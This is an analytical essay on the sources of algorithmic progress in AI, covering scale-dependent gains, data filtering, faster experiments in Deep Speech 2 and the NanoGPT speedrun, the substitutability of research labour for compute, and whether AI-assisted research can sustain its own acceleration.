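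The gain now looks larger than that. Tian, Chen and colleagues (*Towards Greater Leverage*, 2025) trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and found that the advantage over ordinary "dense" models grew with compute. Their formula predicted a gain of more than sevenfold at 10²² FLOP for a model that activates about 3% of its experts at a time. To test this, they trained a model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters per token. It slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same text, while using less than a seventh of the compute.

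Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as evidence that Gundlach's team understated how much progress depends on scale. That seems right for recent models. The understatement matters less for the period up to 2023, because some of the better methods for scaling these models came later.

Other gains shrink as models grow. The best new optimizers that Wen and colleagues tested were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A developer who tested them only on small models would overestimate the speedup on larger ones.

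Filtering the training data can become harmful when enough compute is available. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a sample of raw web pages with about 670 million tokens and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. They trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time on the raw sample and on each filtered version. The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute but the best results with the most compute.

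Large models could learn from text that looks useless. Adding web pages with their words in random order improved the results of a model with 330 million parameters, if it trained for long enough. Shuffling "The capital of France is Paris" still leaves "France" and "Paris" in the same passage, and a large enough model can learn from that.

These results apply when text is scarce. The models went through the same pages many times, and a strict filter leaves so little text that repeating it stops helping. For the full 240 trillion tokens of one web archive, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training without a filter would become the best choice at around 10³⁰ FLOP, thousands of times more than today's largest training runs. Filtering is still worth doing, but its benefit will probably be smaller in much larger runs.

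### Progress measured against an old method

If a company adopts the transformer and never improves its methods again, but quadruples its compute each year, the fitted exponents imply that its gain over the LSTM grows by a factor of 4^0.39, or about 1.7, every year. Comparing its models with LSTMs would therefore show rapid algorithmic progress, while comparing them with its first transformer would show none.

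*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a similar example, a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but, with the assumed twofold gain, doesn't grow relative to dense transformers.

Both answers are correct. Comparing transformers with LSTMs shows how much compute the older method would waste today, but it is a poor way to predict next year's improvement, because no leading developer is choosing between the two.

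A trend fitted to past models can combine the effect of new inventions with the growing benefit of old ones. Forethought separated the two using figures from the first version of the Gundlach paper. With compute growing as it actually did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every seven months. It would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of that 155-fold gain came from the transformer, so progress after its invention was much slower than the 13-month doubling time suggests.

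Small developers have therefore gained less from new methods than large ones. Gundlach's team estimates that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms improved perhaps 20-fold in a decade, compared with 32-fold for chips under Moore's law. The 20-fold figure appears to leave out better data and tokens. With those included, the team's small-scale total is 76-fold, more than the gain from chips.

### How much of the gain comes from data

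Gundlach's team measured how well models predict ordinary web text and ran no experiments on the choice of training data. Users care more about whether a model can answer questions or write code, and data may matter most for those abilities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites the view that "most algorithmic progress is data progress".

Supporters of this view point to models such as Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but does far better on tests. Qwen3's developers trained it on more text, much of which resembled the test tasks, including artificial mathematics and programming problems. Llama 2 may well be better on obscure material that benchmarks don't cover, such as old forum posts. AI companies also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers, which improves models without any change to the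 algorithm.

An experiment from September 2026 compared the gains from newer model recipes with those from newer training data. The researchers took seven published recipes and seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on the combinations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data improved compute efficiency 12-fold, and the newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold.

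Multiplying these gains gives a 44-fold improvement. But when the researchers compared the 2019 recipe and data with the 2025 recipe and data, they measured an improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. The gains from the separate inventions in the transformer also multiplied to much more than the measured total.

The 12-fold figure may not hold at larger scales. Small models benefit from carefully chosen text because they have little capacity, whereas large ones can learn from almost anything, as Mohri and colleagues' results also suggest. The figure also depends on the choice of tests, since web text selected for educational value would probably help less with programming, for example.

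The researchers also warned against concluding that work on model design was unimportant. They thought its main contribution was making larger training runs possible. As models grow, the adjustments to their weights can suddenly become huge or shrink to nothing, memory runs out, and training becomes too slow. Many of the best-known changes in model design removed one of these limits. A test at 10¹⁹ FLOP captures almost none of their benefit, because small models rarely reach the limits.

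### Sutton's bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that the same pattern has recurred over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a more general method that can use far more computation overtakes the program. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation.

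In chess, many researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, and were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes with neural networks that learn which features to detect.

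The scaling formulas show why the lesson is hard to learn. In an invented example, a hand-built method has a reducible error of C^(−0.05) and a general method has a reducible error of 2 × C^(−0.10), where C is compute as a multiple of today's level. The general method starts with twice the error and needs about a million times more compute to catch up. If compute grows only through better chips, at 1.5-fold a year, that takes 34 years, which is longer than most research careers. It takes ten years if compute grows fourfold a year, as it has recently in the largest training runs.

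Speech recognition, another of Sutton's examples, fits his rule less well. Progress with the statistical methods he praises stalled in the 2000s despite faster computers, until researchers adopted deep networks. More computation helps only if someone has found a method that can use it, and Sutton's rule does little to identify such a method early. Sutton also chose his examples after it was known which methods had succeeded, so they can't show how often a general method failed to catch up.

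### Hooker's hardware lottery

A method that uses computation well still needs chips that can run it. Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than competing ideas.

Neural networks are the main example. Researchers had worked out the central ideas by the end of the 1980s, but had to wait for GPUs, which chip makers developed for video games. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats in pictures. A year later, another team did similar work with two processor cores and four GPUs.

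Speech researchers in 1990 lacked both fast enough hardware and good enough learning algorithms. Faster chips would have made those algorithms easier to find.

Counting FLOP doesn't show whether a method happens to suit existing hardware. Suppose a new method needs half as many FLOP as a transformer to reach the same error, but its operations suit a GPU badly, so it runs at 10% of the chip's peak speed, compared with 50% for the transformer. Its compute-equivalent gain is 2, but training takes two and a half times as long, so few developers would choose it.

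The LSTM may have lost to the transformer partly for this reason. Each step in a standard LSTM has to wait for the one before it, which leaves much of a parallel chip idle, while a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once. Beck and colleagues tested a redesigned LSTM that can also train in parallel, and it did well. This suggests that networks with a running memory had more potential than their decline implied. It doesn't prove that they would have won on different chips, since the new design also borrows from years of work on transformers.

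That uncertainty affects every claim about the hardware lottery, because nobody can observe how a losing idea would have done with chips and software built for it. Hooker's concern about the future is easier to assess. As chips become more specialised, ideas that don't suit them become more expensive to try. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns, for example, that chips designed around transformers could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and then refines it.

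### Whether methods follow the compute

Software progress may have depended on growing compute because of what researchers chose to work on. The appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that researchers expected more compute every year and designed methods for it. They had little reason to look for a method that needed far more compute than anyone had, and no way to test one. If compute had stayed fixed, they might have found methods that made better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Economists use the term "directed technical change" for this tendency of inventors to work on whatever their circumstances reward.

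We can't rule this out from the history of language models, because compute kept growing throughout. University researchers have worked with small budgets for years, and the gains at small scale, such as the 15-fold improvement at 10¹⁹ FLOP, are real but fairly slow. But most of the money and many of the best-paid researchers went to large models, so a serious effort to improve small ones might do better.

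The answer matters for proposals to limit the size of training runs. Forethought discusses a proposal for an international limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so after five years a run at the limit would achieve what had once taken 243 times as much compute. It therefore restricts research on algorithms as well. If efficiency at a fixed scale improved by only 1.57-fold a year, the factor would be about 10, and the limit would work for much longer without restrictions on research. But a limit would give every developer a strong reason to look for methods that work well just below it, and past progress is weak evidence of how many they would find.

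## How faster experiments speed up software progress

Researchers usually can't work out on paper whether a change to a neural network will help, so they train the changed network to find out. Faster hardware lets them run these experiments more often. Robin Hanson found this a plausible reason why software tends to improve about as fast as hardware. More frequent experiments could speed up progress even if no method depended on scale.

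### The research cycle

A researcher has an idea, writes the code for it, starts a training run, waits, studies the results and uses them to choose the next idea. Faster hardware shortens the wait, and more hardware lets the researcher start several runs at once.

Running more experiments at once and finishing each one sooner both raise the number of experiments per month, but finishing sooner is more useful when each idea depends on the result of the one before. Suppose a run takes 30 days on one chip and a team has ten chips. The team can test ten unrelated ideas in 30 days by running one on each chip. If each idea depends on the previous result, ten one-chip runs take 300 days and nine chips sit idle. Spreading each run over all ten chips would shorten it to about three days.

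Human work sets a limit on the gain. If thinking, coding and analysis take h days per cycle and the run takes r days, a run that is k times faster speeds up the whole cycle by this factor:

(h + r) / (h + r/k)

If an experiment takes 3 days of human work and a 30-day run, making the run seven times faster shortens the cycle from 33 days to 7.3, a speedup of about 4.5 times. The researcher can then complete 50 cycles a year instead of 11. A further sevenfold speedup of the run would only double the pace again, and even with instant runs, each cycle would still take the 3 days of human work.

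| Run time at first | Whole cycle at first | Cycle with runs 7 times faster | Speedup of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 33 days | 7.3 days | 4.5 |
| 3 days | 6 days | 3.4 days | 1.8 |
| 3 hours | 3.1 days | 3.0 days | 1.04 |

Faster chips help most when runs are long. But researchers often use a faster chip to train a bigger model, so the run takes as long as before.

### Deep Speech 2

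*Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015), a paper from the Chinese search company Baidu, gives an unusually detailed account of what faster runs allowed. It describes a speech recogniser in which one neural network turns sound directly into letters, with some help from a separate language model. Training it took tens of quintillions of FLOP, or three to six weeks on a single GPU. On 8 or 16 GPUs it took three to five days. A team doing one run after another could complete about 12 runs a year on one GPU and about 90 on 8 or 16.

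By spreading each model over all eight GPUs, the researchers could learn from one result before choosing the next experiment. They could instead have trained eight different models at once, one on each GPU, and finished about as many per month.

This took a lot of engineering. Each GPU processed its own share of the recordings, and the GPUs then had to add up the adjustments they had calculated for the network before continuing. The team wrote its own program for this addition, which made whole training runs 2.5 times faster than with a standard program. Moving one calculation from the ordinary processor to the GPUs saved another 10 to 20% of the training time. Altogether, the system was seven times as fast as Baidu's previous one.

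The GPUs also waited for one another at every step, so repeating a run gave the same result. If two identical runs differed, the cause was often a serious bug. Repeatable runs made new ideas easier to debug, which also shortens the human part of the cycle.

The researchers used the speed to try many designs. The table gives word error rates for some of their comparisons.

| Change | Error before | Error after |
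|---|---|---|
| Seven recurrent layers (layers with a running memory) instead of one, with the same number of parameters | 14.4% | 9.5% |
| Batch normalisation, which keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range, in the deepest network | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Starting with the shortest recordings, without batch normalisation | 12.0% | 10.8% |
| Three layers of filters across pitch and time instead of one across time only, on noisy speech | 19.4% | 14.7% |

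Batch normalisation shows why successive runs matter. The most natural way to add it to this kind of network brought no improvement, and neither did a second version. A third version, which normalised over whole recordings, worked. If each run had taken a month, finding it would have taken three months.

On Baidu's internal test of 3,300 recordings, which included strong accents and background noise, the new system had an error rate of 13.6%, 43% lower than the previous system's 24.0%.

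This doesn't prove that faster experiments caused the improvement, because Baidu changed other things too. The training data grew from just over 7,000 hours of speech to 11,940. Amodei and colleagues found that error fell by about 40% for every tenfold increase in data, so the extra hours should have reduced it by roughly 11%, or more if the new recordings were also more varied. The model was also larger. In one series of tests, going from 18 million to 100 million parameters cut the error rate from 10.6% to 7.8%.

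Adam Coates, who directed the laboratory, emphasised scale in a podcast interview with Y Combinator (2017). The team had hypothesised that existing ideas would work much better with more data and a much bigger network. Scaling up also depended on fast training, since the new models needed nearly eight times as much computation per recording as the old ones. To find out how much of the gain came from trying more designs, one would need to compare the team with another that had the same data and final model size but ran experiments slowly.

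### How much compute discoveries have needed

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 methods that the developers of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, used in the first stage of training. For each method, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total compute for all the models its researchers had trained.

Half of the methods took less than 10²¹ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in about 12 days at full speed. The experiments in the original transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight GPUs. The most compute-intensive method on the list, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once, took nearly 10,000 times as much as the transformer experiments.

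Nine methods took almost no FLOP. Most of them rearrange a calculation without changing its result, often to spread it over more chips, so researchers can test them with a few steps of training. These tests can still require a lot of hardware at once. One used chips with the combined speed of nearly 500 H100s.

The discoveries that took the most compute were not always the most valuable. Gundlach's team found two large gains that grow with scale, from the transformer and from Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and data. The transformer was one of the methods on Barnett's list that took the least compute to develop. The Chinchilla study took about 10²³ FLOP because it required training models of many sizes.

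Excluding the nine methods that needed almost no compute, the compute used to make a discovery grew about 2.5-fold a year. On the measure Barnett used, the compute a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. Discoveries may be getting harder to make, or researchers may use whatever compute they have.

Barnett calculated that about half of the methods studied would have been possible even if nobody could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, or more than eight Nvidia H100 chips. Barnett concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. I think the evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the count leaves out failed experiments, most of the later work to check that a method still helps in large models, and everything that companies have kept secret. On the other hand, researchers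 under a strict limit would have used their compute more carefully.

Company budgets suggest that the unpublished experiments are expensive. The published experiments behind all 36 methods used about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Repeating them would cost about $4 million, at $2.50 per H100-hour and a quarter of the chip's top speed. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu attribute about $4.5 billion of that to things other than final training runs. That is about a thousand times the cost of repeating the published experiments.

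Some of that money went to derisking runs, which prepare for a particular final run, rather than to experiments. Outsiders can't split the total precisely because, as Epoch AI notes, they don't know how the company separates "training" from "research" in its accounts. The budget has kept growing, to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can learn which ideas work from their publications and models. It could then use a larger share of its compute for final runs. MiniMax's larger share fits this prediction, but Z.ai's is much closer to OpenAI's. Without its video models, MiniMax's share could be as low as 12%, about the same as Z.ai's. Three companies are too few to show whether the prediction is right.

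### A race to train a small model

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest in which each experiment takes minutes and costs very little. Contestants train a small language model, originally a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, as fast as they can on eight H100s. The model has to reach an average error of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among 27 equally likely next tokens. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) sets out the rules and publishes the code for each record, so the next contestant can start from there.

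| Date | Record | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Starting point, by Andrej Karpathy and others |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon, a new optimizer |
| November 2024 | 5.0 minutes | A new software library for the transformer's comparisons between words |
| January 2025 | 3.0 minutes | Many small changes |
| March 2026 | 1.4 minutes | Many small changes |
| October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | Several changes, including cheaper arithmetic and a table of word sequences |
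| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | Hints from a much larger table |

The record is now about 400 times faster than the starting point, but progress was uneven. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the time stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then began to fall again.

Most of the early gains came from ideas that researchers already knew. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, classified the 77 records set by March 2026, when the total speedup was 31-fold. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted techniques 3.0, and new inventions 1.6. Inventions became more common once contestants had caught up with published research. Only one of the first 20 records relied on a new invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

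Faster runs did little to speed up the contestants themselves, because the run is only part of the research cycle. For someone who spends four hours on each idea, cutting the run from 45 minutes to three speeds up the cycle by only 17%. By early 2025, preparing the code for the chips took about five minutes the first time, which was longer than the run. The low cost probably mattered more. At $2.50 per H100-hour, a run cost about $15 at first and $1 when it took three minutes, so people without a company's budget could take part. The 77 records came from 36 contributors.

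AI agents can do some of the work between runs. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports a two-week trial on a version of the contest that fixes the model and data and counts training steps instead of time. Two agents, based on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, did about 10,000 runs using about 14,000 GPU-hours. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

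The agents were good at adjusting settings and combining known methods, but they failed to improve on the baseline when the company required them to try only new ideas. In its first session, the Anthropic agent spent about 22 hours idle because it had stopped to ask for directions, and faster chips would not have shortened that wait.

Human contestants later moved well ahead again. Prime Intellect then gave 18 AI models up to eight days on eight GPUs per attempt (*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*). The best of them, Claude Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, according to the company's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

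### Which tricks work in large models

The Muon optimizer is the contest's clearest success. Jordan had developed parts of it in an earlier contest to train a small image classifier quickly. Muon then cut the NanoGPT record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, and the developers of two large Chinese models, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, adopted it. Their adoption shows that they considered it worthwhile at their scale, but not how much it saved them. The best new optimizers that Wen and colleagues tested lost most of their advantage in larger models.

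Jordan also tested a whole set of tricks on a larger model. In October 2024, Jordan used the contest code, by then about 3.5 times as fast as the original, to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model matched the original GPT-2 of that size on a test of everyday reasoning and cost $233 to train, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. The 2.5-fold saving suggests that much of the gain remained when the model was twelve times as large, although the two comparisons use different measures. But Jordan expects some tricks to fail at scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network, such as a cap on how confident its predictions can be.

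The latest record looks much less likely to carry over. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) used the machine's idle ordinary processors to build a lookup table of which tokens follow each sequence in 37 billion tokens of training text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

A model that trains for seconds has little chance to memorise a passage that appears only a few times in the training text. On several such passages, including lines from *The Merchant of Venice*, the average error was between 3.4 and 4.6 without hints and at most 0.19 with them. Most of the total gain, however, came from more ordinary phrases, such as birthday wishes. A large model trains on far more text and can memorise more of it, so the same hints would probably help it less.

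METR cites two analyses that compare the contest's methods with the original GPT-2 of 2019. Both estimate that compute efficiency improved about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. Researchers measured a similar gain of 1.57-fold a year from newer recipes and data together at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The contest's fast times are a poor guide to the pace of algorithmic progress because they also reflect better use of the chips and a late start from an inefficient baseline.

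### How cheap runs mislead

A method can look bad in a small model and good in a large one, for the reasons the scaling formulas describe. In Deep Speech 2, for example, batch normalisation raised the error rate from 13.6% to 14.4% in a network with a single recurrent layer. A team that had tested it only on that network would have dropped a technique that was among the most useful in larger ones.

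The other example is the choice of recurrent layer. At 38 million parameters, a more complex type called a GRU had a lower error rate than the simple type at every depth, with 8.2% against 9.5% in the deepest networks. At 100 million parameters, the simple type had a slightly lower error rate, 7.73% against 7.78%, and trained faster. The small tests alone would have favoured the GRU, though the comparison isn't clean because the larger networks also had different numbers of layers.

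Researchers can also judge an idea too early. In Prime Intellect's trial, the agents often tested a new optimizer without first adjusting basic settings such as the learning rate. One also stopped some runs before the learning rate had come down, which is when much of the improvement often appears. The company suspected that the agents had rejected some good ideas as a result, such as an optimizer called SOAP in the first session. Both agents' best results in the last session used a version of SOAP.

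Another problem with running many experiments is that some may succeed by luck. The contest requires enough repeat runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that a new record reaches the target. But someone who tests 100 versions that sit exactly on the borderline should expect about one to pass by chance. METR adds that the published history contains only the ideas that worked, so it doesn't show how many failures each success required.

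Contest rules can reduce some of these risks. A related contest accepts a change only if it also works in models of different depths, which rules out tricks that work at only one size.

### Forecasting large runs from small ones

Developers can't test many ideas at full scale. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 for 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. A cluster that size could complete only two to four such runs a year.

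One solution is to test ideas in stages. For example, a laboratory might try 1,000 ideas at one ten-thousandth of the final run's compute, the best 50 at one five-hundredth, and the best five at one twenty-fifth. Together, these tests would take 40% as much compute as the final run. The weakness is that the first stage eliminates any idea that helps only in larger models.

Researchers reduce this problem by fitting a scaling law to several smaller runs and extending the curve to the size they want. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final error this way, from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute.

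Amodei and colleagues at Baidu trained the same network on different amounts of speech and found that the error rate roughly followed a power law, in which each tenfold increase in data lowers the error by the same percentage. The error rate was 29.2% with 120 hours of speech and 13.8%, or 0.47 times as high, with 1,200 hours. A forecast based on these two results would put the rate at 12,000 hours at 0.47 × 13.8%, or 6.5%, but the actual rate was 8.5%.

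| Runs used for the forecast | Forecast for 12,000 hours | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| 120 and 1,200 hours | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 1,200 and 2,400 hours | 7.9% | 8.5% |
| 2,400 and 6,000 hours | 8.2% | 8.5% |

All three forecasts are too optimistic, but they become more accurate as the runs get closer to the target. One likely reason for the error is that the network stayed the same size, so each additional hour of speech helped it less. This is why studies of language models vary model size and data together.

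Scaling studies use a lot of compute, but far less than a mistake in the final run could waste. Barnett estimates that the study for Chinchilla took about 10²³ FLOP and the one for Llama 3 about 7 × 10²². Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a study of either size would add about 1% or less to the compute needed for such a run.

To choose between two methods, researchers can fit a curve to each and compare the curves at the size of the final run. But slopes are hard to measure precisely. Suppose a researcher trains two models 100-fold apart in compute, extends the curve by another factor of 10,000, and measures the larger model's reducible error 1% too low. The forecast will then be about 3% too low. With a scaling exponent of 0.09, similar to the transformer's, that error is equivalent to using 1.4 times as much compute, so a worthless change could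 look like a 40% gain in efficiency. Larger test runs shrink the error because the curve doesn't have to be extended as far, but each one takes longer and uses compute that could have tested many ideas at a smaller scale.

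## Whether more research labour can make up for scarce compute

A laboratory that lacks the compute for more experiments could hire more people to plan the ones it runs. They could find bugs before a run starts, stop hopeless runs early and look for small tests that can replace large ones. AI systems already do some of this work, and a company can copy them much faster than it can hire people. If extra research labour can replace compute, AI could speed up its own development even with a fixed supply of chips; otherwise, most of the added AI systems would be waiting for experiments to finish.

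### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It appears in a standard formula called the CES production function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution":

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is research compute, L is research labour, and F is the research effort they produce together. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. As σ approaches zero, F approaches the smaller of K and L. When σ is exactly 1, the formula divides by zero, so economists use its limit, K^γ × L^(1−γ).

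Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit each of labour and compute and weights them equally. The table shows how research effort changes if labour grows and compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 30 |
| 2.58 (easy substitution) | 4.6 | about 300 |

If labour cannot substitute for compute at all, the extra researchers achieve nothing. When the elasticity of substitution (σ) is below 1, economists call the inputs complements, and research effort has a ceiling however many researchers the laboratory adds. In this example, the ceiling is 2 when σ is 0.5. When σ is above 1, economists call the inputs substitutes, and there is no ceiling. The difference between the two cases is modest for a tenfold increase in labour but enormous for the increases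 that AI might bring.

### One dataset, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their method assumes that each company picks the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the research it wants to do. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per researcher should rise by σ%. A large σ means the company can easily substitute researchers and compute for each other.

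The data consist of 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts come from a business database, compute prices from GPU rental rates, and wages from company accounts or, where there are none, sources such as job advertisements. When Whitfill and Wu used total research compute as the input, they estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) at 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. When they instead used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean no substitution at all.

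An invented example shows how the same behaviour can produce both answers. A company has ten researchers and enough compute for ten experiments at the scale of its best model. Wages then stay the same while the price of compute halves, and its best model comes to need four times as much compute. The company keeps its ten researchers and still runs ten full-scale experiments, so it uses four times as much compute.

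If the input is compute, its price halved and the company bought four times as much per researcher, which implies an elasticity of log 4 / log 2, or 2. If the input is a full-size experiment, its price doubled, because each one needs four times as much compute at half the price per unit. The company still bought the same number per researcher, which implies an elasticity of zero.

In the data, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but the largest models grew so fast that an experiment at their scale became more expensive.

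Which estimate to use depends on how large an experiment must be for researchers to learn something useful about the next model. Total compute is the right input if runs of a fixed size in FLOP stay informative as the best models grow. If a useful run instead needs a fixed fraction of the largest model's compute, the right input is the number of near-frontier experiments. That fraction can be small. Researchers who can extrapolate from runs at a thousandth of full scale can run 1,000 times as many experiments with the same compute, but the estimate of σ doesn't change unless their ability to extrapolate improves over time.

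Methods that work only at large scale are evidence for the second version. But the compute used for the discoveries in Barnett's survey grew more slowly than the compute used for the largest training runs, so the correct answer may be somewhere between the two versions.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, a ratio that the press had reported for OpenAI in 2024. A different ratio wouldn't matter if it stayed constant. But a constant ratio means that the number of full-size experiments, which the second estimate depends on, doesn't vary in the data. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

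The first estimate also depends on the years covered and how compute prices are calculated. Using only the years from 2020 lowers it from 2.58 to 1.49, and calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89. A value below 1 would make research labour and compute complements, but 0.89 is too close to 1 to tell. The second estimate stays near or below zero in all these checks.

The value of σ matters so much because of what happens when AI replaces human researchers. Whitfill and Wu use this equation for progress in algorithms:

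yearly improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is algorithm quality and θ is a constant. The exponent φ determines whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so labour now grows with A.

If σ is above 1, progress becomes explosive when φ + λ is greater than 1, a condition that may or may not hold. If σ is below 1, compute puts a ceiling on F, and explosive progress requires φ alone to be greater than 1. But if φ were greater than 1, a fixed team of humans would be enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

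Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. An experiment could provide better data. A company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, but the company could use AI agents as the labour, or instead ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

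### What five AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports how five current or former researchers at leading AI companies answered a version of this question in March 2024 interviews. They imagined that 30 digital copies replaced each of their colleagues, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, which would provide 900 times as much research labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent pace, and the copies would run on separate chips.

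Each of the five first estimated how much faster a past project of their own would have gone, then how much faster the whole field would move. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main limit, and one said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute.

| Researcher | Speed of a past project | Progress in the whole field |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times as fast | 10 years' progress in 4 or 5 |
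| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years' progress in 18 months |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly much more | 60 years' progress in 3 |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 years' progress in 3 or 4 |
| 5 | No estimate | 10 years' progress in 1 or 2 |

Forethought summarises the overall speedup as 2 to 20 times. In the equally weighted example above, 900 times the labour would produce a speedup in that range if σ were between about 0.5 and 0.93. This conversion is rough, since progress need not speed up in proportion to research effort. But even the most optimistic of the five expected far less than a 900-fold speedup.

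The researchers disagreed most about how much compute today's experiments waste. One thought that experiments without any bugs would finish only 5% sooner, while two others expected them to go two to five times as fast. A broad definition of a bug includes a correct program that answers a misguided question. Estimates of the speedup from running experiments at smaller scales ranged from 5% to tenfold. A sceptic argued that competent researchers already choose experiments well, and that noisy results limit how much anyone could improve on their choices. Another researcher suggested that a few experiments produce most of the value, so better selection could help a lot.

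They also named work that needs little compute, such as fine-tuning a finished model for a particular job. Fine-tuning depends more on talent than on chips, so a company with abundant labour could make many more specialised models. It could also have its AI workers write training data for the next model. Robotics would gain less, because robots collect real-world data slowly.

The interviewers found the five researchers through their professional contacts and thought them most representative of researchers who expect fast progress. The interviews took place before coding agents became part of daily work, so the answers are guesses about a situation nobody had experienced. Still, the five knew how much of their own time they spent waiting for runs.

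### Following one improvement around the loop

By September 2026 there was some evidence of how much AI helps researchers, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* used it to test whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration. In its main model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if each improvement leads to a further improvement at least as large, without any growth in compute or human labour. The condition is a product of three terms:

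return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI capability > 1

The first term is how much algorithms improve for each 1% of extra research effort. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the paper sets this term at 1%. The third term comes from Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, where a 1% improvement in algorithms raises a model's score by about 0.065 points, assuming the improvement helps as much as 1% more training compute.

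The second term is the least certain. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points have to add 1% to research effort, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's research productivity would have to rise by about 15% when its staff switch to Opus 4.8.

The actual gain seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of only about 0.6%, and each further round is smaller.

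The fourfold figure is probably too high, because engineers tend to overestimate their own speed. Engineering is also only part of research, so the effect on total research effort should be even smaller. Both points support the paper's conclusion that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

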